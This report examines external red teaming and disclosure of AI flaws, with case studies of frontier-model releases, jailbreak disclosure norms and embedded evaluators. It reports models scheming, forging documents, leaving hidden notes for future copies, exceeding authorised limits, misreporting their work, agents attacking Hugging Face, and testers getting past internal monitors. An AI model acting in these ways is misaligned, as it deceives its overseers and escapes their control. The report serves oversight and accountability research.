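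| Delay | More time would probably bring a repair or a clearer answer | The company loses money, and competitors may not wait |
| Withhold | Nobody knows how to repair the flaw and the harm could be severe | The public loses the benefits, and the model may still be dangerous inside the company |
| Release and disclose the risk | The remaining risk is small compared with the benefits | The people who bear the risk had no say in it |

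If anyone can download a model, the company can't restrict users or repair copies they already have. It is therefore easier to justify delaying or withholding such a model than one that runs on the company's servers.

Companies often combine several responses. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and fixed weaknesses that internal and external testers had found. Before the launch, it also announced that only a group of testers would initially have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI still saw the model go beyond its assigned task in a minority of cases, even when the limits were explicit. Its unauthorised actions included simulated attacks on the software supply chain. OpenAI released the model and disclosed the finding.

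### When a test is worth its cost

A test matters to a release decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Before paying for a test, a company can ask what it would do if the testers found the worst thing they were looking for. If it would still launch the same product to the same users on the same day, the test may be useful for the next model but can't make this release safer.

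Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw and that two weeks of outside testing would find the flaw half the time. Testing then has a 5% chance of finding a real flaw. Releasing the flawed model would cause $300 million of harm on average, and repairing it first would cost $40 million, including the extra delay. If the model has no serious flaw, there is a 5% chance that the testers raise a false alarm and the company spends the $40 million unnecessarily. Testing also delays the launch by two weeks, which costs $4 million a week, and the testers charge $1 million.

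- Gain from decisive findings: 5% × ($300 million − $40 million) = $13 million
- Loss from false alarms: 90% × 5% × $40 million = $1.8 million
- Cost of the test: 2 × $4 million + $1 million = $9 million
- Net gain: $13 million − $1.8 million − $9 million = $2.2 million

The test is only just worth doing. If the company would launch regardless of what the testers found, it would gain nothing from the test and lose $9 million. Nobody can know the chance of a decisive finding precisely, but the company only has to judge whether it is above about 4%, the point at which the test breaks even.

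Most of the cost is delay. If the testers could work while the company prepared for launch, the net gain would rise to $10.2 million. Cutting the test short is a worse way to save money. A test of three working days would cost $3.4 million. If it had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the expected gain would be $2.6 million, so the company would lose money even without false alarms.

The result also depends on whose losses count. If the company expected to bear only $60 million of the harm, the gain from decisive findings would shrink to $1 million, and the company would lose $9.8 million by running the test. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore skip a test that benefits society as a whole.

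### Why the criteria should come first

The example assumes that the company would act on a decisive finding. This is hardest just before a launch, when staff have put months of work into the model and can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result. They will find it harder to dismiss if they have already written down which result would stop the release.

OpenAI set one such benchmark for ChatGPT Agent. People without a background in biological safety answered long questions about producing two biological weapons, once with only a search engine and once with both a search engine and Agent. The study was designed to detect a large effect, which OpenAI defined beforehand as 0.6 standard deviations. With Agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one set of questions and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other, so an effect that large was unlikely.

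The study couldn't rule out a smaller effect, which might still matter if many people tried. In its argument for the release, OpenAI used the result as evidence that novices were "unable to gain significant uplift", which is a stronger claim than the study supports. The overstatement is easy to spot because the benchmark shows what size of effect the study tested for.

A useful criterion is one a model could realistically pass or fail. A ban on releasing any model with a known universal jailbreak would have blocked every system in which AISI had found one, and companies would soon have abandoned it. A better criterion is how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For instance, a company could decide to postpone a launch if they find one within 20 hours, and to have different experts repeat the test after the fix.

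Fixed criteria can't anticipate everything, and a faulty test can produce a wrong score. OpenAI's governance framework sets performance levels beforehand but leaves the conclusion to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Some flexibility is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse a bad result, so the company should record who departed from the criteria and why.

### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on what external testers found in ChatGPT Agent before its July 2025 launch. AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair, which began on the older o3 model. All seven also worked on early versions of Agent.

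Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biological safety made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing Agent and found three weaknesses that defeated some layers of protection but not all. It considered Agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure.

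OpenAI patched AISI's seven attacks. For each of the 16 submissions, it either made changes or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group. It also ran two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its staff banned all the active testers.

The Safety Advisory Group then found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried to find them might be banned, and the company could quickly patch any that became public.

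AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* disputes this reasoning. It argues that nobody knew how hard it would be to find new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the known ones, and that a banned user could open another account. A steady decline in the number of attacks found in each round would suggest that new ones were becoming harder to find, but OpenAI gives only the total. AISI had not yet received the updated system for further testing.

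The results for GPT-5.6, a year later, were less encouraging. According to the security vendor Penligent, citing the model's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI had reported and released the model, although AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In both cases, external testing led to fixes, but the published accounts don't show that it affected the decision to launch.

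### Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic's system card describes the model's attempts to forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

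Anthropic's staff had seen similar problems in early snapshots. They also found that these snapshots followed harmful instructions too readily, partly because the company had accidentally left out some training data. Anthropic released a later checkpoint after judging that it was about as prone to deception as other models on the market. The system card reports no second Apollo test, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's own assessment that the problem was largely solved.

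Anthropic literally followed Apollo's advice, because it never released the snapshot. But companies rarely release early snapshots anyway, and Anthropic already knew about much of the problem. The advice may have made the repair more urgent, or it may have changed nothing. A reader would need to know what Anthropic had planned before it received Apollo's report to tell which.

Outside reviewers' influence is easier to trace for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, they reviewed OpenAI's attempt to train dangerous versions of the model. OpenAI says they identified gaps that mattered to the decision, and that it addressed those gaps.

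According to the models' system card, for example, OpenAI added questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures but kept an existing set that reviewers wanted removed because it contained errors. Refusing some advice isn't a sign of bad faith, especially when a company publishes its reasons for readers to judge. OpenAI concluded that even the versions deliberately made dangerous did not reach its threshold for high capability. The reviewers improved the evidence behind the decision to release the models, but it is unclear whether they could have prevented the release.

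### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled an October launch. The Associated Press calls it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) and attributes the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

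*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised limits, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem staying within limits, so outside testing may have drawn attention to the issue, but the accounts of the decision credit internal tests.

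OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. According to the summary of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems similar to one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have done better on the evaluations that decided the earlier case, but OpenAI hasn't explained what standard it used then, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same one.

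GPT-6.2 Astra also provides the clearest example of an outside finding that changed a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, even with the outer biological filters switched off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested this way refused only 2.1% of requests.

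SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the version with the filters off refused all the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

The 2.1% overstates the danger of the flaw, because every version with full production safeguards had always refused the requests. The repair still mattered, because an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. The perfect score came from the same test, so it is weak evidence about other requests for the same kind of help. But the order of events leaves little doubt that SecureBio's report led to the change.

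### Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This gives specialists abilities that would be risky to offer everyone, but it makes safety depend on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

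METR and AISI both tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, so the restriction on 5.2 continued an existing policy. The outside tests can't have prompted that policy, though they may have supported it.

Anthropic went further later that month. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a statement by Dario Amodei that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing. Amodei presented both as the company's own decisions and didn't mention any outside finding that prompted them.

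### Is external red teaming theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues reviewed past exercises and research and found little agreement on what red teaming was for, what testers should examine, or which decisions the results should inform. They accepted that red teaming could be useful, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater".

Outside testers found specific flaws in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-6.2 Astra that the company then repaired, so their work wasn't theatre in the sense of having no practical effect. The gpt-oss reviewers also changed an experiment on which the release depended. A company that wanted only good publicity could have hired less capable testers and kept quiet about their findings.

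The charge is more convincing for release decisions. The public record of these five cases doesn't show outsiders stopping or delaying any launch that the company would otherwise have gone ahead with. Apollo came closest, but its advice was about an early snapshot. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. The clearest case of outsiders changing the terms of a release is still DALL-E 2 in 2022, when they persuaded OpenAI to start with trusted users.

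In August 2026, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, as well as an incident in which OpenAI's agents took coordinated action against Hugging Face. That failure probably did more to slow OpenAI than any outside test it had commissioned.

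However, the public record may understate outsiders' influence. A model that is never released usually gets no system card, so a successful warning could go unreported. Companies may also abandon a risky plan because they expect testers to object. But companies choose what to publish and have good reason to mention cases in which they listened.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. His argument also applies to the good examples of outside testing. OpenAI was free to ignore SecureBio's preliminary report, and the public wouldn't have learned what OpenAI had ignored until SecureBio published its findings two weeks after the launch. Companies could make it much easier to judge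 their testers' influence by publishing, next to each serious finding, what they had planned to do before they received it.

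## Reporting attacks without teaching attackers

When a company publishes what its outside testers found, other people can check its claims and protect their own systems, but attackers can also learn from the findings. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. But if the company publishes nothing, the public has to trust that the testers were thorough and that the company fixed what they found.

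Companies usually don't have to choose between publishing everything about an attack and publishing nothing, because a report can include some details and leave out others. Most of what readers need to judge a release is of little use to someone who wants to copy the attack.

### Five levels of disclosure

This table suggests who needs each level. Vetted researchers are outside experts whose identity and purpose a developer or government has checked.

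| Level of detail | Developer | Rival developers | Governments | Vetted researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | At once | At once | At once | At once | By launch |
| Effort and outcome | At once | At once | At once | At once | By launch |
| Class of weakness | At once | At once, if their models may share it | At once, if the flaw is severe | Before the repair, if they can help | After the repair |
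| Steps to reproduce it | At once | Only if the attack works on their models | Only the staff who retest | Only those who check the repair | Rarely |
| The dangerous output | Only the people who grade it | No | Only specialists who judge severity | Only to settle a dispute | Never |

The public learns far more from the effort and outcome of an attack than from the existence of a flaw, since AISI's experts nearly always find one. Whether a jailbreak took ten minutes or seven hours is very informative to readers, but it only helps attackers decide whether to try it.

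In deciding how much detail to publish, the hardest question is whether to name the class of weakness. Naming it lets other developers check for the same problem and researchers work on a general solution, but it also shows attackers where to look.

The steps for reproducing an attack let another expert confirm the flaw and test the repair, but they also let an attacker repeat the attack. The model's output needs even tighter control, because instructions for a weapon, for example, are still dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them has stopped working. Other developers can usually check their own models for the same flaw with harmless stand-in requests.

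### The comparison with computer security

Security researchers and software vendors have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in software reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator alerts every affected vendor, agrees with them on a limited period of secrecy, and publishes an advisory once fixes are available.

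CERT/CC has worked this way since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They describe a traditional embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still privately tell other affected parties. The embargo protects users while the vendor works on a fix, and its end date gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

This system is harder to apply to AI models, partly because their flaws are hard to remove completely. A programmer can often find and replace the faulty lines in a program. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine-learning models are instead shaped by data, so their flaws are often harder to pinpoint but can still be easy to exploit.

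Researchers at Amazon found a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new filter in response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so an embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone might never end. The parties should instead agree on a date or a retest result that would end it.

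Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. If a researcher publishes an attack as soon as one developer has fixed it, other developers' models may still be exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs. Software vendors face a similar problem when they share code, but they can check whether their product contains the faulty component, whereas someone usually has to try a jailbreak on each model to see if it works.

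A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Old copies of other software stay in use too, but most users want security updates because the flaws endanger them. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Keeping a particular jailbreak secret may not help much against such a user, who can also train the safeguards away.

A software advisory lets users protect themselves, but members of the public can't install anything that protects them from a stranger with a jailbroken model. The main reason to tell them about an attack is therefore to hold the company to account. Businesses that build products on the model can do more to protect themselves, because they can add their own filters.

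Melissa Hathaway argues that AI is changing the balance between finding software flaws and repairing them, because frontier models can find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed. The abstract of her article appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). AI companies shouldn't assume that the embargo periods they borrow from software disclosure will remain suitable.

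### How much to publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current secrecy protects companies' reputations more than it protects the public. Companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to be lenient. Researchers who feel ignored may post their attacks on social media. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

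Barton-Cooper and Gleave mostly argue for telling more people about attacks, without making every detail public. They agree that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly, and they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. They have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes some of its results, but the companies that write the secrecy rules have at least as much at stake.

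The case for less openness is that nobody can withdraw a published attack, so attackers can still use it if the fix turns out to be partial or a rival's model has the same weakness. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, takes this into account. It combines how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

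Secrecy only helps if attackers can't easily find another way in. Research by one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Hiding one of those jailbreaks would achieve little. Secrecy helps more when a model takes experts many hours to break, because an attacker couldn't easily find a replacement. Anthropic's scale for scoring jailbreaks also creates an awkward incentive, since a company can lower a jailbreak's score by keeping its discoverer quiet.

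The arguments for openness and secrecy conflict less than they appear to. The case for openness is strongest for the effort an attack took, its outcome and, once the weakness has been fixed, the class of weakness, while the case for secrecy is strongest for the steps of the attack and the output the model produced.

The Fable 5 episode shows why outcome matters so much. On 12 June 2026, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. If Anthropic's own account is right, the most important fact about the jailbreak was how little it added to what attackers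 already had. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

### What testers may publish today

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, who all sign non-disclosure agreements. The main terms are:

- Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first approve each publication in writing.
- The outputs of any model version that isn't public by the planned publication date are confidential, as is work based on them.
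- The terms of the contract are themselves confidential.
- In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

After a launch, the second term no longer covers the released version, but it still covers early checkpoints and helpful-only models, which the public never gets. Testing these versions often reveals the most about a model's dangerous abilities. Without OpenAI's permission, assessors may therefore have to wait two years to publish the results, or longer if they involve trade secrets.

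OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But its published approval clause doesn't limit its grounds for refusal. A fairer contract would list those grounds, set a deadline for the review, and let testers say publicly when the company has withheld something. The last term matters because a company can remove important evidence even from a report it allows, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research speed.

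Bug bounties can have stricter disclosure rules. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and Anthropic's bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

After the suspension, Anthropic adopted more open rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with Anthropic's secretive biology bounty to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. A better reason for treating the two fields differently would be that defenders can often fix a software flaw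 quickly once they know about it, while protection against a new pathogen takes far longer.

Elsewhere, many researchers have nowhere suitable to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In the wider industry, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of the 264 companies they examined had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

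Companies can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it to share jailbreak data and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

### Reporting tests of dangerous knowledge

Capability tests raise a similar problem, because a question about making a weapon can be hazardous in itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. A report should state, for example, which threat a test relates to, what score would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, which safeguards were on, and how human experts performed.

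The standard offers two ways to handle sensitive details. A developer can black out most of an example question, provided that readers can still see how hard the task is. The developer can also give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. The public can then rely on that body instead of the developer, but only to the extent that the body is trustworthy.

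*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met each of eight, and at least one partly met each of another eight. None met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

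Much of the missing information would not have helped an attacker. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, but OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio ran its recommended format, in which the model must identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result, so readers could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

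McCaslin and colleagues limited the first version of the standard to benchmarks, so a company can meet every criterion and still say nothing about jailbreaks. The standard also covers only the quality of reporting, so a dangerous model can have an exemplary report.

### Researchers who test without permission

Many people test released models without an invitation. Their findings come too late for the release decision but can lead to repairs and inform the next one. These researchers risk suspension as well as a refusal to publish, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, companies often block safety research through such terms or suspend researchers who report flaws.

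The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments to protect researchers. The legal commitment is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, even if it exposes the company to criticism. The technical commitment would protect researchers' accounts. In return, researchers would have to respect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business.

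Companies have adopted parts of this. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* reports that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft, extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, found it unclear whether the protection applied to problems with the model itself, because OpenAI's main bug bounty excluded jailbreaks.

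In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a safe harbour that other organisations can adopt for good-faith AI research. The shared text is useful, but it protects researchers only from organisations that adopt it. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over their own research programmes.

Legal protection doesn't help researchers who can't work out where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable, citing *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025), which covers the disclosure of flaws by outsiders. *FLARE-AI* also compares 12 reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Filling in all the forms for a flaw that affects a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

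The FLARE-AI tool turns one form, with only six required fields, into a standard report that a researcher can send to several developers, coordinators and databases. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts can review the report, arrange disclosure among affected companies and give the flaw a public identification number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When the tool launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that they are working on delivery to the rest. A researcher therefore needs to confirm that each developer has received the report.

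### One flaw at five levels

In a hypothetical case, two outside experts find a universal jailbreak of a new model's cybersecurity safeguards six weeks before launch. The attack also works on one rival's model.

| Level | What the report would contain | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Outside testers found a universal jailbreak, and the developer repaired it | The public, at launch |
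| Effort and outcome | The experts needed 11 hours and unlocked 9 of 10 test requests. After the repair, two other experts found no new jailbreak in 30 hours | A government institute at once, with the retest to follow, and the public at launch |
| Class of weakness | The filters were less reliable in languages that were rare in their training data | Rival developers and the institute at once, and the public after both developers' repairs or after 90 days |
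| Steps to reproduce it | The language, exact prompts and settings, with harmless stand-in requests | The developer, the affected rival and the institute's testers, in an encrypted file |
| The dangerous output | The model's full answers to the nine requests | The developer's graders and one cleared expert |

The experts can warn the rival only if their contract allows it, so the developer has to agree to this before testing begins. The 90-day limit keeps a slow rival from delaying publication indefinitely. If the rival hasn't fixed the flaw by then, the experts can publish the type of weakness but keep the language and prompts confidential.

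The public version contains nothing that an attacker could copy, but it gives readers enough detail to question the fix. By the rule of three, 30 hours of testing without a success is consistent with a rate as high as one jailbreak every 10 hours, and the original attack took 11 hours. The developer has shown that it fixed this jailbreak, but the next one may be just as easy to find.

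## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

Most outside testing happens in the last few weeks before a launch, on a finished or nearly finished model. By 2026, several evaluators thought this was too late. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued for giving outsiders the same access as employees.

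### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Employees often use a new model long before its public release, often as an agent with access to the company's code and computers. Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks of losing control arise during this period. A misaligned model might start running inside the company without anyone controlling it, or interfere with the training of its successor. A test shortly before public release would be too late to prevent this harm.

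Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The same model is more dangerous at a company whose monitoring misses some of its agents, or whose staff don't follow up on alarms. Testers who receive only the model can't check for either problem.

Apollo's last reason for placing evaluators inside the company is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Outside testers can do little about this except design more convincing tests. Evaluators inside can also read records of the model's ordinary work for employees, when the model had less reason to think anyone was testing it.

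This argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident independently, and METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about it to the US Senate.

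The incident is good evidence that testing only the finished model leaves a gap. It is weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would fill that gap, because OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access and didn't prevent the attack. Apollo also had an interest in that conclusion, since it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Testing the finished product is still necessary, because earlier versions lack some of the safeguards that the public will face.

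### Early work inside companies

Evaluators had already done some short projects of this kind. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' written reasoning for its pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies.

That March, METR also published the results of a three-week test in which one staff member tried to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also succeeded. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

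These exercises are red teaming in the narrow sense, aimed at a safeguard that customers don't see. They took about as long as METR's tests of GPT-5 and needed only one or two people, so a company can benefit from inside access without setting up a large programme.

A longer placement needs a clearer question. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a company's past incidents of misbehaviour, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Apollo concentrates on "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

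1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An outside evaluator with access only to the finished model could red-team it for a tendency towards subversion. To judge the training incentives, the evaluator would also need to see the training data and records of which behaviour training rewarded. Checking how the company uses the model internally requires its logs, and checking whether it can detect subversion requires access to its monitors.

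The list partly answers Ajeya Cotra's worry that companies don't make standardised safety claims an outsider could confirm or refute. But some claims on the list are much easier to refute than to confirm. One logged attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but logs that show none are only weak evidence for it if the monitoring missed some of the agents.

### The September promises and the November placements

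In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing AI development. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

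Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as staff of several evaluation organisations, who would benefit from better terms. They asked companies to:

- choose evaluators that have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, a condition that Accenture would struggle to meet at Anthropic
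- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements
- allow evaluators to speak directly to the board and to publish their evidence, after a redaction process that has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property
- protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings
- give them the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

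When OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, METR was already working inside Anthropic. Besides Apollo and METR, OpenAI chose Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each project. The table compares these projects with METR's assessment at Anthropic.

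| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Six | METR staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 | Continuing collaboration |
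| Scope | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Systems and records | Scores of unreleased models, and data on computing, staffing and AI use | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A few models, at least one of them internal, with written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform |
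| Talks with staff | About 15 interviews | Approved staff, with others only after OpenAI is informed | Where OpenAI agrees the work needs them | Where OpenAI agrees the work needs them | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | METR controls its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact anything non-public | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models | Lessons learned, as the work progresses |

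METR will examine a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI selected. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It matters for misalignment because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. Within the run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo regards these "meta-transparency" rights as essential to the project. Its reports can state which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers still won't see the missing evidence, but these rights make it harder to mistake a narrow assessment for a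 complete one.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

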